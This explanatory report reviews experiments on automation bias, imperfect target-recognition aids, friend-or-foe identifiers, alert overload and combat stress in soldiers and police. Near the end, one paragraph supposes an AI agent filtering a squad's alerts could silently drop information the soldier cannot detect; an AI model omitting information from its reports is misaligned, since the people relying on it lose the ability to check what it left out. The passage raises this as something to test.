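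Automation bias is hard for the person affected to notice. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which 12 observers looked for a mobile missile launcher in radar pictures. They saw the same 180 pictures with and without four boxes marking possible targets. The boxes made them more confident but, overall, no more accurate or faster. When all four boxes were in the wrong place, they did worse than with no boxes. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles.

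Every picture in that experiment contained a launcher, so an observer who distrusted the boxes knew there was still something to find. A soldier watching an empty field doesn't have that reason to keep looking.

False alarms can also cancel an aid's benefit without misleading anyone, because each one takes time to reject. See and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Jauer and others in which operators designated the right target 67 per cent of the time without help. With an automatic aid, they did so 93 per cent of the time when it produced no false alarms, 90 per cent with one false alarm per picture, and 67 per cent with three. The large drop between one false alarm and three suggests that an operator can reject one bad cue with little loss of performance, but not several.

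Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied the two kinds of dependence in people monitoring simulated drones. In early experiments, frequent false alarms made people slower to act on alerts, while frequent misses made them watch the raw picture themselves and neglect their other work. A later experiment found that false alarms had both effects, apparently because they lowered trust in the whole system. Wickens and Dixon also reviewed earlier studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none.

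The widely quoted 70 per cent figure is a poor guide for buying a sight because two aids with the same reliability can make completely different mistakes.

### A gunner who also runs a robot

Army planners had proposed a three-person tank crew with no one free to control its ground robot, and modelling suggested giving the job to the gunner. When Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested this, gunners found about 30 per cent fewer targets around their own vehicle. The researchers then tried to recover the loss with aided target recognition (AiTR) software.

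In the first test of the aid, its alerts were always right. According to a later chapter from the laboratory, *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, 20 students drove a simulated 15-minute route past 10 enemy soldiers and 10 civilians. They had to shoot the enemies, report the civilians, operate the robot and answer spoken questions. A belt with eight small vibrators buzzed on the side of the body nearest an enemy, sometimes together with a red dot on the gunner's screen. The aid never pointed to civilians.

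With the alerts, the students found over 84 per cent of the enemies and also did better with the robot and the spoken questions. But they found only 28 per cent of the civilians, compared with 45 per cent without any aid. The alerts had made no mistakes, so better software would not have prevented this. The students had stopped looking around between alerts, which is much like attentional tunnelling. For a gunner in a town, knowing where the civilians are could matter as much as finding the enemy sooner.

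In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) then made the aid unreliable. They gave 12 students an aid prone to false alarms and 12 others one prone to misses. Each student did three runs, in which they either watched the robot's video, supervised it as it drove itself, or drove it with a joystick.

Both aids were right on 12 of 20 occasions, a reliability of 60 per cent. The false-alarm-prone aid alerted to all 10 enemies and gave 8 false alarms. A gunner who looked wherever it pointed would have found every enemy and could safely have ignored the rest of the view. The miss-prone aid alerted to only 2 of the 10 enemies but gave no false alarms, so a gunner could have trusted its alerts completely but had almost no reason to assume an area was clear when it gave none.

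The results below average the three runs, except in the last row.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 10 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| Enemies found | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians found | 36% | 49% |
| Robot's targets found while driving it by joystick | 77% | 64% |

The gunners seem to have adjusted to both aids, but not fully. With the false-alarm-prone aid, they failed to find a third of the enemies even though an alert had pointed to every one, which looks like the cry-wolf effect. With the miss-prone aid, they found far more than the two enemies it pointed to, so they must have searched for themselves. This extra searching may explain why they noticed more civilians, and why they did worse with the robot when driving it took most of their attention.

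The groups were small, with 12 people in each, and only the last of these three differences in performance was statistically significant within this experiment. When the researchers added comparable runs from the earlier test, gunners found significantly more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one. The participants were students at two screens, not soldiers. After a false alarm, they looked at a place with no target, which wasted time but could not lead them to shoot the wrong person.

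### People who switch attention easily

The clearest difference in the experiment was between people who rated their attention control as low and those who rated it as high. Participants rated it before the test in a 21-item questionnaire, with statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another". Those with low ratings found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid. Chen and Terrence reported that those with high ratings did better with the miss-prone aid, but according to the later chapter, they found enemies about equally well with either.

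The researchers think people who struggle to do several things at once rely on the aid because they have to. Relying on it helps if it points to every enemy and hurts if it misses most of them. People who are confident in their multitasking check for themselves, so misses harm them less, but they are also quicker to dismiss correct alerts. With the miss-prone aid, people who scored low on multitasking found fewer enemies as the robot took more of their attention. This suggests that overload can cause automation bias, though the comparison seems to rest on seven people.

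Splitting 24 participants by aid and by questionnaire score leaves about six in each group, which is too few to justify choosing gunners by their scores. But the pattern fits the inconsistent results from the drone studies, because a sample with more confident multitaskers would make false alarms look worse. It also gives a reason to doubt questionnaires about trust, since high and low scorers rated their trust in the aid about the same even though they used it differently.

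The vibrating belt was meant to help the gunner, whose eyes were already busy with two screens. In the first test, 65 per cent of participants said they relied mostly or entirely on the belt, and 15 per cent on the red dot. In the second test, the figures were 41 and 36 per cent. People who did better on tests of spatial ability tended to prefer the belt, while those who did worse preferred the dot. Chen and Terrence think the dot may have drawn the latter group away from searching the scene.

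Participants found the fewest civilians when they had the belt alone, and somewhat more when the dot appeared as well. The belt left them free to look away from the gunnery screen, where the civilians were, and the dot probably drew their eyes back because it was on that screen.

### Friend or "unknown"

A soldier who mistakes a friendly soldier for an enemy can kill him. The US Army began developing electronic identifiers after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 Americans. In the infantry version, a soldier points his rifle at someone and sends a coded laser signal. If that person wears a working transponder, it replies and the soldier's device indicates "friend". Otherwise the device indicates "unknown".

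The system can confirm friends but never enemies, so "unknown" could mean an enemy, a civilian, an ally with different equipment or a comrade with a dead battery. The hardware's estimated reliability was near 99 per cent, but that figure does not cover friends who aren't wearing it.

Dzindolet and colleagues showed college students pictures of terrain on a computer, some containing a camouflaged soldier, and gave them an aid that was right 60, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. The students were more likely to over-rely on the aid than to under-rely on it, and its reliability made little difference to how they used it. They only had to detect a soldier, not identify his side, and mistakes had no consequences. The researchers called for tests closer to combat. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, later tested an automatic combat identification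 aid with live ammunition.

Twelve military police soldiers fired an M16A2 rifle at targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each run had 10 enemy targets and 5 friendly ones, distinguishable only by their camouflage. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and to minimise hits on friends. They wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. In some runs they had no identifier, and in others they could press a button to hear "friend" or "unknown". The reliable version of the identifier correctly identified all five friends. The "60 per cent" version identified three, and played "unknown" for the other two and for every enemy.

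The table adds up how many friendly targets the 12 soldiers shot at, out of 60 in each condition.

| Light through goggles | No identifier | 60% identifier | 100% identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

Without help, soldiers shot at a third of the friendly targets even through clear goggles. The perfect identifier prevented every such mistake. The imperfect one cut the total from 83 to 38, a large improvement for an aid supposedly below the 70 per cent break-even point. It was right on 13 of all 15 targets, or 87 per cent, when counted as Chen and Terrence did, so the two "60 per cent" figures measure different things.

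Kogler attributes the remaining mistakes to soldiers over-relying on the identifier in the dark, but the numbers support this only weakly. With the 60 per cent version, no soldier shot at more than two friends in any run. This would be expected if soldiers spared every target labelled "friend" and sometimes shot at the two friends labelled "unknown". If they had judged those two as they judged friends without the identifier, they would have shot at about 33 friends in total. They shot at 38, and the difference could be chance.

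Some shift towards shooting would also have been sensible. Two-thirds of all targets were enemies, but after an "unknown" from the 60 per cent version, the chance that the target was an enemy rose to 10 in 12. A soldier who then fired more readily was using the identifier correctly, but still shot some friends as a result.

This reasoning would be disastrous in a town. Suppose 10 enemies, 10 friendly soldiers and 200 civilians are in the streets, and the identifier recognises six of the friendly soldiers. It would label the other 214 people "unknown", though fewer than 5 per cent of them are enemies. Because the experiment included no civilians, soldiers may have learned from it to read "unknown" as "enemy", which would be dangerous almost anywhere they might use the identifier.

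The identifier did not measurably slow soldiers down. They took an average of 1.9 seconds to question a target, yet fired at enemies after 3.3 seconds with the identifier and 3.4 without. In both cases, they missed the chance to shoot at about one enemy in ten. The extra step presumably made the decision easier. But pressing a button takes little effort on a calm range, and the result may not hold when stress is already affecting a soldier's shooting.

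### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

One remedy is to tell soldiers how often the aid is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with 24 people in a simulated friend-or-foe task. The aid's reliability varied, and half the participants were told what it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when the reliability changed. But participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability did not predict how much they relied on it, so a correct belief may not be enough to ensure appropriate reliance. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put the aid's reliability on the display so that users did not have to remember it.

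Knowing the identifier's reliability helped soldiers much less in the live-fire trial. Kogler told them the reliability before every run, but afterwards they said they had relied on the 60 per cent version only about ten percentage points less than on the perfect one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The darkness of their goggles made a much larger difference, and they used the identifier when they couldn't see, whether or not it was reliable.

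The soldiers' response is more reasonable than it looks. "Friend" was always correct with either version, so they had no reason to trust it less. Only the meaning of "unknown" had changed, and a single figure of 60 per cent does not make that clear. The robot experiments had a worse form of the same problem. According to *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, participants knew that the alerts were unreliable, but the same warning applied to an aid that never missed an enemy and to one that missed eight in ten.

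A more useful briefing would give separate figures for each of the aid's answers. Soldiers using the false-alarm-prone aid would hear "about half the alerts are real, and it hasn't missed anyone", and those using the miss-prone aid would hear "every alert is real, but keep searching". No one appears to have tested whether soldiers briefed this way would do better than soldiers told "60 per cent", though the experiment would be cheap to run.

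Recent work does not make the problem look easier to fix. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) compared two ways of helping people use an automated adviser. Making the adviser more transparent helped somewhat, but feedback meant to match people's trust to its performance did not make them more accurate in deciding when to use it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured automation bias in soldiers deciding whether to shoot, so the best direct evidence still comes from studies of the simple identifiers and radar boxes of 15 to 30 years ago.

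Better evidence is increasingly needed because designers now want the software to do more than find people. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, used virtual reality to study how a soldier's headset might show a computer's uncertain assessment of who is a threat. A threat assessment suggests whether a soldier may shoot, while a box only shows him where to look. If he follows the assessment without checking it, the software has in effect made the identification.

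The share of flags that are right can change during a patrol, so even a soldier who understood the figure perfectly could not rely on it for long. In the hypothetical market, 15 per cent of flags were right, while in a crowd where half the people were hostile, 95 per cent were. A soldier who walks from the market into an ambush needs to trust the same yellow box much more within seconds, and then much less when the shooting stops and the residents come out.

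## What happens when several sensors and alerts compete for one soldier

A soldier on patrol would have to deal with fifty false alarms in a market while also answering a radio, reading a map, watching a street full of people, and perhaps following a drone's video. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) predicted that Land Warrior, the Army's early soldier-worn computer, would give infantry more to read and think about. Whether a soldier can keep up depends on how fast the demands arrive and on whether they require him to look at different things at once.

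### Why two pictures clash more than a picture and a voice

Wickens developed multiple resource theory to explain why, for example, a driver can follow a conversation but cannot safely read a letter. He treats attention as several limited supplies instead of one, and distinguishes seeing from hearing, thinking about places from thinking in words, and taking in information from acting on it. He also separates the sharp central vision people use to read from the wider vision they use to stay upright. Two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same supplies, and even more if both are hard.

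Using the weapon sight and reading the map on her chest both require sharp vision and a sense of where things are, so the patrol leader can do only one at a time. A radio message that second squad has passed the well interferes less because it leaves her eyes free, but she still has to picture where the well is, which takes the same kind of thinking as reading the map. Gunfire may also drown out the message.

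The theory is more useful for comparing pairs of tasks than for predicting what an overloaded person will do. It gives no rule for which task she will drop, which matters because a soldier who stops watching the street is in more immediate danger than one who stops reading the map.

### Why overload comes suddenly

Even when alerts use different senses, a soldier has to handle them one at a time if each needs a decision. Suppose he takes six seconds on average to check an alert. Ten alerts a minute would fill all his time. He can fall behind even at nine a minute, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Three may come at once, and he has only six spare seconds a minute to catch up.

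The simplest mathematical model of a queue gives the average wait before he starts checking an alert:

wait = s·ρ/(1−ρ)

Here s is the checking time and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the soldier's time that alerts occupy. Let W be the wait before he starts checking a new alert. The new alert waits for all the alerts already with him, and each needs s seconds on average, so W is s times their number. That number is the arrival rate multiplied by the time an alert spends with him, W + s. The arrival rate times s is ρ, so W = ρ(W + s), which rearranges to W = ρs/(1 − ρ).

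| Alerts a minute | Share of time occupied | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 seconds | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 24 seconds | 3.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 54 seconds | 8.1 |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The wait grows from 6 seconds at five alerts a minute to 24 seconds at eight and 54 seconds at nine. In 54 seconds, a man can walk about 75 metres. A soldier who coped well in training at eight alerts a minute could therefore be in serious trouble at nine.

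The model assumes that alerts arrive randomly and independently, that most checks are short but a few are long, and that the soldier handles alerts in order and never gives up on one. It also assumes that the rate stays constant long enough for the average to settle. If every check took exactly six seconds, the waits would be half as long. Real alerts are likely to bunch more than the model assumes, because one gunman can set off several sensors, and that would make the waits longer.

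The least realistic assumption is that the soldier does nothing but check alerts. If he can spend only half his time on them, each one effectively takes 12 seconds, and five a minute fill that time. A real soldier would also start skipping alerts or glancing at them long before he had eight waiting, so his overload would show up as missed alerts and careless checks instead of a long queue. The numbers illustrate how overload can build up and are not measurements of any soldier or sight.

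Six seconds is at least a plausible checking time. In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) had 29 soldiers look for threats in a simulated city while a robot asked them which route to take or which building to examine. The soldiers took 3.8 to 5.1 seconds on average to answer, depending on how the display presented the question. The simulation paused for each question, so they could not come under fire while answering. Even so, they chose correctly only 45 to 72 per cent of the time.

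### Shooting while doing sums

A soldier who is waiting to check an alert may also have to decide whether to shoot. In a US Army Research Laboratory study, *The Effects of Mental Workload*, Scribner and Harper (2001) tested this combination using arithmetic and memory tasks in place of alerts. They had 16 Marines shoot at targets that popped up 50 to 300 metres away for four seconds. Half of the 24 targets in each run were friendly, marked by a white circle on the chest. The Marines' performance on both tasks changed significantly when they also had to shoot, presumably for the worse.

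Scribner, in *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Target Characteristics on Soldier Shooting Performance*, then made the friendly targets harder to recognise. Some had grey circles instead of white, and some targets stayed up for only two seconds. Twelve infantrymen fired from a supported position in a foxhole, with and without spoken sums to solve. They were told to keep up their shooting even if they did worse on the sums. *Effects of Cognitive Workload on Decision Accuracy, Shooting Performance, and Cortical Activity*, by Kerick and Allender, reports that they still shot at friendly targets at a significantly higher rate when they were doing sums.

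This result is the most direct evidence that a second stream of information can lead soldiers to shoot the wrong person. The soldiers heard the sums, so the sums did not compete for their visual attention. The conflict must have come later, when the soldiers had to hold numbers in mind while deciding what a grey circle meant.

Kerick and Allender did not find the same effect in their own experiment. Seventeen Marines and an Army Ranger fired a modified rifle in a simulator, at targets that were brown for enemies and green for friends. Doing sums while they fired had no significant effect on their shooting or their friendly-fire errors. It raised their average workload rating from about 20 to 47, though, and recordings of their brain activity suggested they were working harder to keep up.

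Low error rates may explain the difference. Kerick and Allender's participants made friendly-fire errors 0.6 per cent of the time when targets stayed up for four to six seconds, and 2.9 per cent when they stayed up for two to four. With so few errors, an effect of the sums would have been hard to detect. Telling brown from green may also have needed too little attention for the sums to interfere with it.

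Burke (2007), in *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance*, tested a setup closer to the equipment that soldiers now carry. Ten officer cadets shot at black pop-up figures and spared green ones while still images from a simulated drone appeared in front of them. They pressed one of two extra triggers to report whether each image contained a possible target. Watching for targets in the drone images did not significantly lower the cadets' shooting accuracy, although multiple resource theory predicts that two visual tasks should interfere badly with each other.

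Burke suggests that the drone task was too easy to interfere with the cadets' shooting, but this is hard to believe because on average they identified only about 20 to 34 per cent of the targets in the pictures. They seem to have protected their shooting by largely neglecting the drone, although equipment faults removed four of the ten cadets from that part of the analysis and may have affected the others. In Burke's other experiment, students memorised unit numbers and locations heard through headphones. Their shooting did not change significantly either, but they recognised fewer of the units when an enemy was on the screen.

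People therefore seem to neglect the second task before they neglect the shooting. This is good discipline on a range, but in the field the neglected message could report that a friendly squad has moved into the next building. Mental load may also slow the shooting itself. Simon, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Load Impairs Time to Initiate and Complete Shooting Tasks*, found that student officers under mental load took longer to start shooting and to finish.

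### Four squads and four sets of sensors

More sensors could still be worth the extra attention if they left soldiers better informed. Turner and Carstens (2004) tested this in *Virtual Environment Study of Sensor Mix Effects on Ground Soldiers’ Situational Awareness* with four Canadian infantry sections of ten. Each section attacked and defended buildings in a simulated village while wearing small forearm displays. They did this with each of four sensor sets, and each larger set included everything in the smaller ones.

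The simplest set had ground sensors around the village that distinguished people from vehicles by sound, vibration and magnetism. The next set added a drone with an infrared camera, and the third added fixed cameras inside the village. The richest set added software that detected and classified targets, more cameras and a second drone. The researchers paused the mission at four points to ask questions such as how many enemies were on an objective. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

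| Stage of the mission | Ground sensors | Plus one drone | Plus fixed cameras | Plus automatic detection and second drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 17 | 20 | 30 | 29 |
| After the attack | 18 | 9 | 28 | 22 |
| Planning the defence | 31 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| During the defence | 22 | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Overall | 22 | 24 | 32 | 30 |

Overall, only the fixed cameras brought a significant improvement over the previous set. The most advanced sensors, including automatic detection, added no measurable benefit. They may have helped during the defence, when soldiers stayed in one place and had more chance to use them, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

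Turner and Carstens suggest that the squads had reached the point where more sensors brought little benefit. The soldiers could have been overloaded, or the extra sensors could have mostly repeated what the cameras had already shown. The experiment didn't measure workload, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Observers did notice that soldiers in the attack had very little time to look at their screens and often couldn't get a drone into position in time.

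The comparison is also seriously flawed because each set of sensors was always paired with the same script for the enemy and civilians. Earlier tests had suggested that the scripts were equally difficult, but the answers to individual questions cast doubt on this. During the defence, 75 per cent of soldiers with the fixed cameras correctly answered a question about the enemy's intentions, compared with 13 per cent of those with the richest set, which included the same cameras. A gap that large is much more likely to come from the script than from the sensors.

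In one script, the soldiers with the single drone got only 9 per cent of the answers right after the attack, mainly because they assumed there were enemies outside the village when there were none. The sensors had correctly shown nothing, but the soldiers didn't believe them. Such doubt is sensible if a sensor can miss things, but it means that an extra sensor can't save a soldier any searching until he trusts it when it finds nothing.

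Even with the best set, soldiers answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Turner and Carstens wonder whether the questions were too hard. If they weren't, the soldiers knew very little about what was happening in the village, despite having cameras all over it.

### Accurate reports that came six minutes late

In the summer of 2008, the Army tried a much larger network in real woods and buildings. Bowman and Thomas (2009), in *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network*, studied 39 soldiers who scouted for a live opposing force with ground sensors, robots, drones, radios and several kinds of portable computer. The soldiers formed two platoons and a small headquarters. One platoon could share its robots' pictures over the network, while in the other only the operator saw them and had to describe them by voice.

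The reports were accurate, but the written ones arrived late. The sergeant who led the opposing force rated about nine in ten reports from each platoon as medium or high in detail, and reported positions were within 20 metres of the enemy's real ones. Written reports took an average of 6 minutes and 11 seconds to arrive. A man walking at an ordinary pace would cover half a kilometre in that time, so a position accurate to 20 metres was of little use if he was moving. In one mission, a platoon warned that enemy vehicles had escaped from a village two miles away. By the time the other platoon received the warning, the vehicles were already among its soldiers.

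The network and failed devices caused some of this delay, but at least two minutes passed before anyone pressed send. Soldiers had to combine what they saw with what the sensors showed, turn pictures into text, and pass the result to a platoon sergeant, who waited until he had enough to write a report. His position resembled that of the soldier in the queue, except that he let information accumulate on purpose.

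Soldiers rated their frustration at about 57 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and their mental demand at 43 (52 for leaders). Bowman and Thomas call these scores high but acknowledge that the questionnaire has no agreed danger level. They also list several ways in which leaders carried a heavier load, but their analysis found no significant difference between leaders and other soldiers.

The platoon with the shared network rated its own performance at 53 on average, against 74 for the other platoon, although its reports were, if anything, slightly better. Its forearm displays for text messages hardly worked, and a team simulating cyberattacks concentrated on it because the connection to the other platoon's network was too slow. The study therefore can't show whether sharing more pictures helps or harms a platoon, but it does show that soldiers' satisfaction can depend more on whether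 their devices work than on how good their reports are.

Bowman and Thomas conclude that the technology improved decisions but reduced soldiers' awareness of their immediate surroundings. They base this on field observation and the soldiers' ratings. One soldier complained of "Way too many soldier icons" on a map, and another warned that a device could make its user lose track of events. Their conclusion is believable, but their objective scores covered the reports about the enemy, and they did not test whether a soldier looking at a screen failed to notice someone coming up beside him.

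### Drone detectors in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine now carry pocket-sized detectors that beep or vibrate when they pick up a drone's radio signal. This is probably the largest use so far of automatic alert devices worn by individual soldiers, but there appear to be no public measurements of how often the detectors go off, how many of the alerts are false, or how they affect a soldier's other work.

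A simple detector alerts a soldier that a drone is near but does not show where it is or what it is about to do, so he has to look and listen for himself. If drones are overhead for most of the day, the alarm will sound for most of the day and stop giving him new information. A silent alarm does not mean the sky is clear, since some drones give off no radio signal. A study of how soldiers adjust to these problems over months, and which alerts they learn to ignore, would be more informative than another short simulator trial.

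### Sending fewer alerts, or putting them in order

Near the limit, a small reduction in alerts shortens the wait considerably. In the queue example, filtering out one alert in nine cuts the average wait from 54 seconds to 24. Making each alert quicker to check could help even more. At nine alerts a minute, five-second checks would cut the average wait to 15 seconds.

Rafael and Elbit both offer ways to limit what each soldier sees, but neither company has published a test of whether this prevents overload. Any filter will also sometimes remove an important alert.

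Simplifying the picture can also lead to more mistakes. Barber and colleagues compared two versions of the robot's question about buildings. One put coloured boxes around the buildings. The other also greyed out part of the robot's view and added detail to the view from above. Soldiers rated the second version as more usable, but chose correctly 45 per cent of the time with it and 57 per cent with the plain boxes. For questions about routes, they reported a lower workload with short, bold arrows than with longer ones but again made more mistakes, so an army that relied only on soldiers' ratings would have chosen the less accurate display both times.

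Ranking alerts by urgency keeps all of them but changes how long each one waits. Suppose that a third of the nine alerts a minute are urgent, that software identifies them perfectly, and that the soldier always checks an urgent one next. Urgent alerts then wait about 8 seconds on average and the others about 77. The overall average is still 54 seconds, because he has just as much to check. Ranking helps a great deal if it is right. But if the software ranks a gunman as routine, the soldier will take more than a minute on average to get to that alert, compared with 54 seconds if he checked alerts in the order they arrived.

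### Using sound and vibration

Vibration has better experimental support than most of the remedies. Savick, Elliott and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Audio and Tactile Cues on Soldier Decision Making*, had ten soldiers act as commander and gunner of a simulated tank. The soldiers searched for targets on one screen while three robots on a second screen occasionally sent requests for help. The request was a visual signal, a sound that seemed to come from a particular direction, or a buzz from a belt of eight vibrators around the waist.

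The soldiers responded fastest to the belt and reported the lowest workload with it. That fits multiple resource theory, because their eyes were already busy. Response times to the sound and the visual signal did not differ significantly, and workload was highest with the sound, although the theory also predicts that the sound would do better than the visual signal. Judging where a sound comes from may take more effort than feeling which side of the belt is buzzing.

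Different senses can also support each other. Savick and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Glumm and others in which adding directional sound and vibration to a visual cue led to faster first shots and more hits. But a buzz can carry only a simple message, such as "look left", and the soldier then has to use his eyes to find out why. If the buzz helps him start each check sooner but doesn't shorten the check, the queue remains as long as before. The soldiers in the 2008 experiment were also sitting in a quiet laboratory, where they could notice a buzz much more easily than if they were running in body armour.

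### Giving the alerts to one soldier

A squad could instead have one member watch the sensors and tell the others what they need to know. The others would then keep their eyes free and hear the information rather than read it from a display, which is consistent with multiple resource theory. Squads may do something similar anyway, since the second in command did about half the marking in the 2015 hand-off trial.

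An alert waits an average of 1.5 seconds when four soldiers each receive two alerts a minute, but 24 seconds when one soldier receives all eight. Sending all the alerts to one person works only if many of them are duplicates that the person can dismiss together, or if that person has few other duties. In the 2008 exercise, platoon sergeants combined scattered observations into accurate reports, but combining them was one reason the reports were late.

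No published experiment seems to have compared a squad in which everyone gets the alerts with a squad in which only one soldier does. Testing this would take a simple change to a trial like Turner and Carstens's, where the platoon leader already decided which critical information to send to everyone and left the soldiers to call up the rest.

### Matching the flow to the soldier

A system could also hold back routine alerts while a soldier is busy, but it would have to detect when he is busy. In *Predicting cognitive load and operational performance in a simulated marksmanship task*, researchers asked participants to remember strings of three or six numbers while shooting. Software used their speech, movement, breathing and heart rate to distinguish the easier condition from the harder one, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.58 at predicting how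 well they would shoot, so it could detect mental effort but gave almost no indication of whether that effort was doing any harm. Gait gave it the most information, which could be a problem in combat because a soldier lying behind a wall isn't walking.

Letting soldiers request information when they want it avoids having to guess when they need it. When Barber and colleagues tried this, the soldiers changed how often they requested reports from the robot depending on how difficult their main task was. But Turner and Carstens saw that soldiers in an attack often had no time to request anything. A warning about a gunman behind them is no use if they have to ask for it. A sensible compromise would be to send soldiers a few urgent warnings automatically and let them request the rest, but someone would still have to decide which warnings are urgent.

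An AI agent could take on that decision along with the filtering, merging and ranking, and then tell the soldier in a sentence what had changed. In 2008 people spent two or more minutes preparing each report, which suggests how much time an agent might save. It might also notice that three marks on a house came from a single sighting. But no published trial appears to have given such an agent to a rifle squad and counted what it left out. Counting omissions matters more than measuring the time saved, because a soldier who no longer sees the separate streams cannot easily tell when the agent has dropped something. If a sergeant's reports stop mentioning the east side of the village, the soldier can ask why, and the sergeant could admit that he had stopped watching it.

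## What combat stress does to attention and shooting decisions

Most participants in tests of cues and alerts were rested, fed and in no danger. A soldier in combat may be frightened, hurried, exhausted, overheated, hungry and short of sleep, often all at once. These stressors weaken different abilities, and a targeting aid could compensate for only some of the losses.

Vigilance is keeping watch for something that rarely happens, and working memory is holding information in mind while using it. The table shows which way the evidence points for each stressor, but not how strong that evidence is.

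| Stressor | Vigilance | Working memory | Reaction time | Choice to shoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Much worse after three days | Worse | Slower, with many responses missed | No clear effect after one night |
| Fear | Often sharper for danger | Worse under intense stress | Often faster shots | More shots at harmless people among police; unclear among soldiers |
| Time pressure | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Barely enough time to react | More friendly-fire errors when targets appear briefly |
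| Exertion and heavy loads | Little direct evidence | Worse under load | Slower decisions | Little direct evidence |
| Heat | Varies with the task | Worse, especially with dehydration | Little change in moderate heat | Little direct evidence |
| Hunger | Mixed results | Mixed results | Mixed results | Little direct evidence |

Researchers seem to have measured exhausted soldiers' aim much more often than their decisions about whom to shoot, although those decisions matter more for human supervision.

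### Lost sleep

Trainees for the US Navy's SEALs, a special operations force, go through a "Hell Week" of hard training with very little sleep. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, tested the visual vigilance of 68 trainees before the week and again about 73 hours into it. The trainees detected 90 per cent of targets before the week and 53 per cent during it, and their correct responses slowed from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds.

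False alarms also nearly tripled, but some of these were probably real detections that came too late, because the test counted any response after two seconds as a false alarm. The rise in both misses and false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it would normally be that the trainees had become worse at telling targets from the background and had not just shifted their threshold.

The 53 per cent figure understates the loss, because three of the four groups had taken caffeine about an hour earlier. Trainees who received a placebo detected only 39.5 per cent of targets, while those who took the largest dose, 300 milligrams, detected 61 per cent. Caffeine therefore seems to have reversed about two-fifths of the loss over the week, which suggests that much of it came from sleepiness rather than from the cold, effort and harassment.

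These results fit a rule of thumb in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* (Belenky, 1994) that useful mental work falls by a quarter for every day awake. If each day removes a quarter of what is left, 42 per cent remains after three days. The placebo group kept 44 per cent of the trainees' original detection rate. A match on one test could easily be luck, but it gives an idea of the scale of the decline.

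The trainees also shot worse. They took one and a half times as long to sight a target, their shots were much more spread out, and they missed 17.5 per cent of targets. Caffeine made no significant difference to these results.

Tharion and colleagues also describe older research in which sleep-deprived people slowed down to stay accurate when they could set their own pace, but made errors when the task set the pace. Infantrymen in earlier trials could still group their shots on a stationary target after 90 hours awake, if they took their time. Between 48 and 92 hours without sleep, they hit a quarter fewer pop-up targets. A tired soldier can likewise take longer to read a map, but he cannot slow down a drone or a stream of alerts.

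A targeting aid can help most with vigilance, because sleep loss doesn't affect software. A trainee who detects 53 per cent of targets misses 47 in 100. If an aid found 90 per cent and he found 53 per cent of the rest, together they would miss about 5 in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a rested soldier using the same aid. This calculation assumes that the targets the aid misses are no harder to see than the others, and that the trainee searches as hard as he would without it. The gunnery experiments with imperfect alerts give reason to doubt the second assumption, and a sleepy soldier has more reason to rely on the aid than the students in those experiments had.

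One night without sleep may do much less harm. In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 15 Dutch special forces operators and 17 support specialists cleared virtual rooms before and after a sleepless night. They walked through the rooms with replica weapons, under orders to shoot anyone holding a firearm. The sleep loss did not significantly affect how often they shot unarmed people or how well they checked the rooms for threats.

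The test could have missed a real effect. It included only four chances to shoot an unarmed person by mistake, with operators averaging 0.27 such errors and specialists 0.88. Everyone took the test after losing sleep second, so practice may have offset tiredness. They also took that test in the morning, and lost sleep does about twice as much damage at night.

Mental fatigue can impair soldiers' decisions even when they haven't lost sleep. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, 20 infantry soldiers on a live-fire range made worse decisions about when to shoot after a mentally tiring task. Watching a targeting aid's display for hours could plausibly have the same effect, which would make the aid one of the stressors.

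### Fear and the decision to shoot

The clearest experiments on fear and shooting used police officers. In *Shoot or don't shoot* (2012), Nieuwenhuys and colleagues showed 36 of them videos of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered. To make the officers anxious, the researchers switched on a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at them. With the cannon on, the officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. They also shot less accurately, and responded faster when the suspect had a gun.

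Anxiety did not appear to change the officers' eye movements. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to happen and less on what they could see. If so, making a suspect's hands easier to see may not prevent mistaken shooting decisions, because the officers were already looking in the right places.

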